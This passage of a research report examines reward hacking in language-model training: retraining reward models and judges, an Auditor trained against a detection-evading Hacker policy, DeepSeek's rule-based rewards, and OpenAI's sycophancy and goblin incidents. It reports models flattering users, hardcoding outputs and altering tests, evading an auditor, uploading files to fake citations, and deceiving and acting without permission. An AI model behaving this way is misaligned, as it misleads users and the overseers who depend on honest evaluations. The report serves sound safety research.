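| Updated on its own labels, with hidden states | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the reward model without the hidden states helped on chat but hurt considerably on summaries. When the update used them, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the chat experiment's public preference dataset also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% or 78.6%, depending on the policy. The hidden states seem to carry useful information, since replacing them with random noise lowered the chat win rate to 25.4%.

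These results are encouraging but don't test Greenblatt's cycle, because no outside check identifies which high scores are undeserved. The win rates also come from policies trained alongside the reward model. A new policy would have different hidden states and might find errors in the reward model that those policies never reached.

### Training a fresh policy against the repaired evaluator

Adding opening sentences to the training data accounts for only a small part of the improvement in Zhao and colleagues' retrained judges. Training on ordinary verdicts alone lowered the 7B judge's average acceptance of empty answers from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the opening sentences lowered it to 0.1%. The added sentences made a larger difference in the worst case, which matters because a policy needs only one weakness to exploit. The highest acceptance rate for any empty answer on any problem set fell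 from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The repair did not make the judge too strict, since its agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.90) was close to that of the judge trained without the opening sentences (0.91). But a fixed list of strings is a much easier test than a policy that can try thousands of different outputs. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying phrases at the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the answer, which the added examples did not cover.

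Bukharin and colleagues did attack their repaired reward models again. They added about 1,000 of the new comparisons to the original data, trained a reward model from scratch, and trained an attacker against it. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. They also report that ordinary policies could train against the repaired reward models for three times as many steps as before without signs of reward hacking. Greenblatt's argument predicts this result, which took few examples and no additional human labels.

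But every attack relied on disagreement between two reward models, so the repaired model may still have errors that both models share or that only another kind of search would find. In Go, the defended program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, then lost to one it had not trained against. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the effort needed for repairs grows slowly or exponentially.

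### An auditor for the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model frozen and trained two other models. A policy called the Hacker earned reward for high scores and for avoiding detection, with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. A small classifier called the Auditor used the reward model's internal activations to estimate whether a response was good or an exploit.

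The Auditor needed examples of both. The good ones were human-preferred responses that had also passed a check specific to the task. Choosing the exploits was harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses really were good. Beigi and colleagues gave each one a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the Hacker's response's score lead over the human-preferred response, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures how closely two directions in the reward model's activations match: the one from the rejected response to the Hacker's, and the one from the rejected response to the preferred one. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 3, so that G is 1. If C is 0.95, S is only 0.05 and the Hacker's response resembles a better version of the preferred one. If C is 0.2, S is 0.8 and the response is probably an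 exploit.

The Auditor then stayed frozen while a new policy trained. The policy's reward was the reward model's score multiplied by the Auditor's estimate raised to a power, usually 2. On a test set of equally high-scoring responses, the Auditor's estimate averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring these averages leaves 79% of the reward for genuine responses and 4% for exploits.

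Beigi and colleagues tested this on three behaviours: *sycophancy*, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees; writing long answers; and *code gaming*, which includes hardcoding expected outputs and altering the tests. Some code gaming is therefore tampering. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, including those with two reward models that they had repaired by retraining.

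| Training of the policy | Sycophancy | Answer length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with the method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 198 tokens | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

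Retraining on the Hacker's outputs removed 73% of the rise in sycophancy, 79% of the rise in length and 46% of the rise in code gaming. A fresh policy still exploited the retrained reward model, though much less than the original one. Retraining also lowered the policy's helpfulness score from 79.2 with the original reward model to 70.4, compared with 78.6 with the Auditor.

Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor does better than retraining because it checks every response throughout training, while retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. This explanation is doubtful, because a retrained reward model also scores every response, and both it and the Auditor were frozen. The advantage may instead come from the Auditor's ability to remove nearly all of a suspicious response's score without changing how the reward model ranks ordinary answers.

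The final policy also had no incentive to evade the Auditor except to raise its own reward. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to withstand such a policy because it had trained against a Hacker trained specifically to evade it. A test as strict as the one in Go would train a new Hacker against the finished Auditor.

### How far one correction reaches

Whether retraining takes exponential resources, as Gleave worries, depends on how much a correction for one exploit helps with others. Beigi and colleagues measured this by training an Auditor on one behaviour and using it during training on the other two. This test used a different starting policy, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

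| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Answer length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |

An Auditor trained on sycophancy worked nearly as well against long answers as one trained on length, and the reverse was roughly true. Neither helped much with code gaming. Corrections therefore generalized, but mainly between exploits that the reward model represented in similar ways. If this pattern is typical, the number of corrections needed depends on how many distinct families of exploit exist, not on how many variants each has. That would mean far fewer corrections than in Gleave's worst case, but three behaviours are too few to show how many families a policy might find.

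At the other extreme, a patch can block one exploit and nothing else. Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the first pattern a policy had exploited. A new run then exploited a different pattern, only 10 or 20 steps later in training than the original run had exploited the first. The judge already had this second flaw, and the policy already wrote the pattern that triggered it. Blocking the first exploit gave the policy time to collect enough rewards from the second to reinforce it.

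Their timing rule can be used to estimate how long a series of such patches might delay exploitation. Suppose five patterns have exposures of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Exploitation of a pattern begins after about 280/exposure steps, so it begins at step 47 for the first pattern. Blocking that pattern delays exploitation until step 56, and blocking the next three in turn delays it until steps 70, 93 and 140. After the fifth patch, no remaining pattern has a high enough exposure for exploitation to be likely within 300 steps. The first patch adds only about nine steps, so the early patches look almost useless even though the full series works.

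A series might need to be longer than the initial exposures suggest. In three of the six unpatched runs with two planted patterns, the less exposed pattern later replaced the first, although its initial exposure was 0.89 to 1.46, below the lowest exposure at which any pattern had been exploited in the main runs.

A retrained judge should do better than a rule that blocks a single pattern, because it can also learn to reject similar patterns. Zhao and colleagues trained judges on examples that contained only opening sentences, and the judges learned to reject colons and blank spaces as well. But this generalization has limits, and a policy can still exploit the judge if it finds one pattern outside them.

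### Does temporary exploitation leave a trace?

Greenblatt also assumed that an exploit does little harm before people correct it. He doubted that occasionally rewarding a policy for exploits would much affect its behaviour elsewhere. Gleave was less sure, and worried that rewarding bad behaviour might strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach this part to avoid detection instead of removing it.

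Beigi and colleagues found some evidence that exploitation spreads. A Hacker rewarded only for code gaming gave in to users' mistaken objections 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2% before training. Training on sycophancy likewise raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. But the Hacker had trained to evade an Auditor, which is harsher pressure than ordinary RLHF applies. The experiment also did not test whether the effect remains after the reward is corrected, which is the part of Gleave's worry that matters most for repeated repairs.

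To avoid the problem, Gleave proposed that developers train a policy against the current reward model, use human feedback on its outputs to correct the reward model, and then retrain the policy from its earlier state. They would repeat this until people approved of the result. The final policy would never have earned reward for the exploits that people caught. If each stage took two failed attempts, training the policy would take about three times as much computation, plus the additional human labels. Gleave suggested using this slowdown to measure how serious the lack of robustness is.

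### Exploits that people approve of

All these repairs need a source of correct labels. People were a poor source in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, where reinforcement learning raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41% to 65%. New labels from such evaluators would mostly train the reward model to score the exploit highly.

More labels of the same quality would make this worse. Suppose nine people judge each wrong answer independently, and every wrong answer is equally convincing. A majority would approve 29% of the wrong answers if each person accepts 41% of them, and 83% if each person accepts 65%. Greenblatt's calculation of how many labels are needed therefore works only while people reject most bad outputs.

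Groups of people with unlimited time had produced the correct answers for this task, so correction was still possible, but each label took more work. That wouldn't work for outputs that nobody can judge in a reasonable time. Gleave thought one possible solution was to train the evaluator to recognize outputs that people would be unsure about and send them to a more careful process. He expected this to be difficult, but perhaps easier than making the evaluator right about everything.

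An Auditor would not solve the problem either. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures caused by defects in the preference data. If people prefer flattering answers, flattery lies in the same direction as their other preferences, and the suspicion score will be low.

### How the arms race differs from Go

As with the Go defences, retraining reward models worked well against the exploits it was based on, but less well against a new opponent. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, that opponent was only an ordinary policy, not an attacker built to find new flaws.

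In other respects, the developer of a language model has several advantages over the defender of a Go program. The Go program was a finished product that had to withstand any later opponent. A reward model has to hold up only until the next update, against one policy whose training the developer controls. The developer can stop a run, limit the policy's KL divergence or return to an earlier version, but the Go defender had no such control over the adversary. Most of the computation in the nine rounds of Go went into finding attacks, whereas ordinary training of a language model already searches for the relevant exploits.

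The Go defenders got free, correct labels from the rules of the game. A language model's developer has to buy reliable labels or generate them automatically, and the automatic methods work best on errors that are already easy to recognize. The developer's main advantage, though, is that the evaluator doesn't have to be robust in general. This advantage shrinks as the policy trains for longer between evaluator updates, or as its outputs become harder for people to check.

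## What have AI developers reported from their own training runs?

Most of the experiments on reward models and AI judges used small policies, and in some the researchers planted the flaws themselves. AI companies train much larger policies for longer, and outsiders know about those runs mainly from what the companies publish. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have reported problems with their reward signals.

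### Why DeepSeek rewarded reasoning by rule

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers two models that reason at length before they answer. After learning to predict text, the first model, R1-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems. Its reward came entirely from fixed rules. One rule checked the model's work by comparing its final answer with the known one or running its code on test cases. Another rewarded the model for marking which part of its output was reasoning and which was the answer.

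DeepSeek decided against reward models for this training because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. It gives no figures, so readers can't tell how soon the hacking began or how much damage it did. Its other reason was that retraining reward models takes a lot of computation and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek had a simpler option than Greenblatt's cycle of corrections because a program could check the answers, but it doesn't claim that the cycle would fail.

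R1-Zero's policy wrote 512 outputs in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million. An output with a probability of one in 100,000 would have come up about 53 times even if training never made it more likely. The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, would have done little to suppress an exploit. By Lambert's formula, an exploit that started at one output in a million would need a reward advantage of only 0.014 points to make up most of the best policy's outputs. DeepSeek also reset the penalty every 400 steps to measure divergence from the latest policy, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to its starting point.

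The rules resisted exploitation well enough for the policy's accuracy on AIME problems to rise from 15.6% to 77.9%. But rules work only where a program can recognize a good answer. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month earlier, recommends rules wherever possible because they are hard to exploit. For that model, DeepSeek still used a reward model to decide whether free-form answers matched a reference and to grade creative writing. It trained the reward model on examples that included the reasoning behind each score, which it believes reduces reward hacking on some tasks.

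### A helpfulness reward for 400 steps

DeepSeek also wanted the second model, R1, to be good at conversation and writing, so it needed a learned evaluator. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons labeled by an AI judge, its own DeepSeek-V3. The judge assessed each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The reward model had the same architecture as the policy.

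DeepSeek reports that the policy exploited this reward model anyway. Its evidence is a chart in which the reward rises during training while the policy's results on Codeforces, a series of programming contests, get worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. If the batches were as large as before, the reward models scored at most about 205,000 outputs in those steps, and an output with a probability of one in 100,000 would have come up about twice.

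The chart is weaker evidence of exploitation than DeepSeek suggests. The reward model scored helpfulness, and Codeforces measures programming. A policy could become more helpful and still lose some programming skill, because training for one ability can weaken another. DeepSeek saw a mild case of this with a reward that used no learned evaluator. When it rewarded a smaller model for keeping its reasoning in one language, the model's coding results fell slightly, and DeepSeek accepted the loss because the reasoning was easier to read. Evidence of exploitation would have to show that the reward kept rising while people stopped finding the answers more helpful.

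### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains what it thinks went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included more recent data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

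An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and user feedback, and a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 3 points higher on feedback.

| Weight of user feedback | Advantage of the flattering answer |
|---|---|
| 15% | −0.4 points |
| 20% | −0.2 points |
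| 25% | 0 points |
| 30% | +0.2 points |

If the weight starts at 15% and three separate changes each add 5 percentage points, any one change leaves the frank answer ahead, but all three together make training favour flattery. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and testing each change separately would miss the reversal. It also tests the combined model, but those tests failed to catch the problem too.

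OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions, a decision it now calls wrong.

The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because OpenAI's trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgement that the new reward signal used. People who reward flattery in the training data will probably reward it in the trial too. Eisenstein and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they measured quality with a reward model trained on the same data as their ensemble. The expert testers provided a more independent measure, but OpenAI had only their impressions to weigh against favourable numbers.

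After the release, OpenAI monitored feedback and early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. Users had not rated the new outputs that the policy wrote in training, so a learned reward model presumably predicted their ratings. Those predictions may have been accurate. If so, the mistake was to treat a quick reaction as a measure of what is good for someone, and OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), does blame too much focus on short-term feedback. Retraining the reward model on more ratings would then not have helped, for the same reason that more labels from misled evaluators don't help.

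Most of the remedies in OpenAI's longer account concern testing. The company said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user trials looked good.

### A reward for goblins

The second OpenAI case did less harm, but the company traced it to a particular reward and published some figures on its frequency. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not alarmed until the habit became much more common with GPT-5.4.

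The creature words were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions on average as any other. OpenAI then compared the policy's outputs that contained creature words with its outputs for the same training task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. OpenAI doesn't say what produced this reward, but it was probably a learned evaluator, because there is no known formula for scoring how playful a text is.

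Mentioning goblins has the features that made exploits easy to learn in the smaller experiments. A policy told to be playful will sometimes mention a creature without being trained to, and a creature metaphor fits almost any subject. The policy could also add these metaphors one at a time.

OpenAI gave this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company thinks later training reinforced the habit by reusing the models' outputs as fine-tuning examples. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Correcting the evaluator does not remove an exploit that has already entered the training data in this way.

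In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding product. Greenblatt and Gleave had disagreed about whether rewarding an exploit for a while does lasting harm. Here the effect outlasted the setting that produced it, although GPT-5.5 started training too early to be a test of how well all the fixes work together.

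The goblin mentions were also unusually easy to investigate, because anyone can count a rare word. If the same reward had favoured a slightly overconfident tone, employees would have had no odd word to notice or search for.

### What graders may see

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents check the training data, and that developers tune automated graders to penalize attempts to exploit the training environment. It also recommends that graders not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This is meant to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, since a policy rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions.

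The restriction should also remove some opportunities for exploitation, because reasoning that merely sounds good cannot raise a score if the grader never reads it. A wrong but convincing final answer can still score well, though, and the grader cannot notice when the reasoning behind an answer is unsound. DeepSeek had used two reward models. The one for helpfulness saw only the final answer, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the one for safety read the reasoning too.

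These recommendations don't show how often OpenAI's graders have been wrong. OpenAI calls full safety cases (structured arguments that a risk is acceptable) an "aspirational north star", in a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

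### Misbehaviour with other causes

Many of the incidents that companies report provide no evidence about learned evaluators. For example, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that tampered with the tests in coding tasks.

Other cases are hard to classify because the public accounts don't give the cause. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected behaviour. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) mentions one in which models uploaded files to the internet to create citations. This would be close to exploiting the grader if it rewarded answers for having citations without checking where they came from, but the grader may have been irrelevant if something else led to the uploads.

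The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled that month. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. These reasons for the cancellation describe the model's behaviour, not its cause. OpenAI hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model, a plan similar to Gleave's proposal to return a policy to an earlier state after a failed attempt.

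### How much the reports can establish

The GPT-4o and goblin cases are good evidence that reward signals can push a commercial model in a direction its developer did not intend, since OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid both and neither makes the company look good. They provide little evidence of how common such errors are. OpenAI warns that its six reports describe single instances, don't indicate how often misalignment occurs and don't cover every known case. The goblin account includes many percentages, but it concerns one faulty reward and doesn't state how many other rewards OpenAI examined.

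Published cases are also skewed towards errors that people can see. Users and employees noticed the flattery and the goblins, and neither problem was discovered through a falling test score. An exploit that misled the evaluator, the developer's tests and the users would go unreported.

A clean result is therefore more reassuring when the developer's tests are more independent of the evaluator. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a policy has learned a serious exploit. A clean result lowers that chance to 41% if the tests share most of the evaluator's errors and would catch the exploit only 30% of the time, but to 9% if the tests are independent and would catch it 90% of the time.

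Outside assessors may soon provide better evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organizations in November 2026. Depending on the assessment, the organizations may see training data, evaluation results and versions of a model saved during training. Of the four, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations.

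A third, Apollo Research, plans to publish a report on whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. That question is narrower than whether graders overrate bad outputs, and it would not have covered the flattery or the goblins. Under the terms Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.
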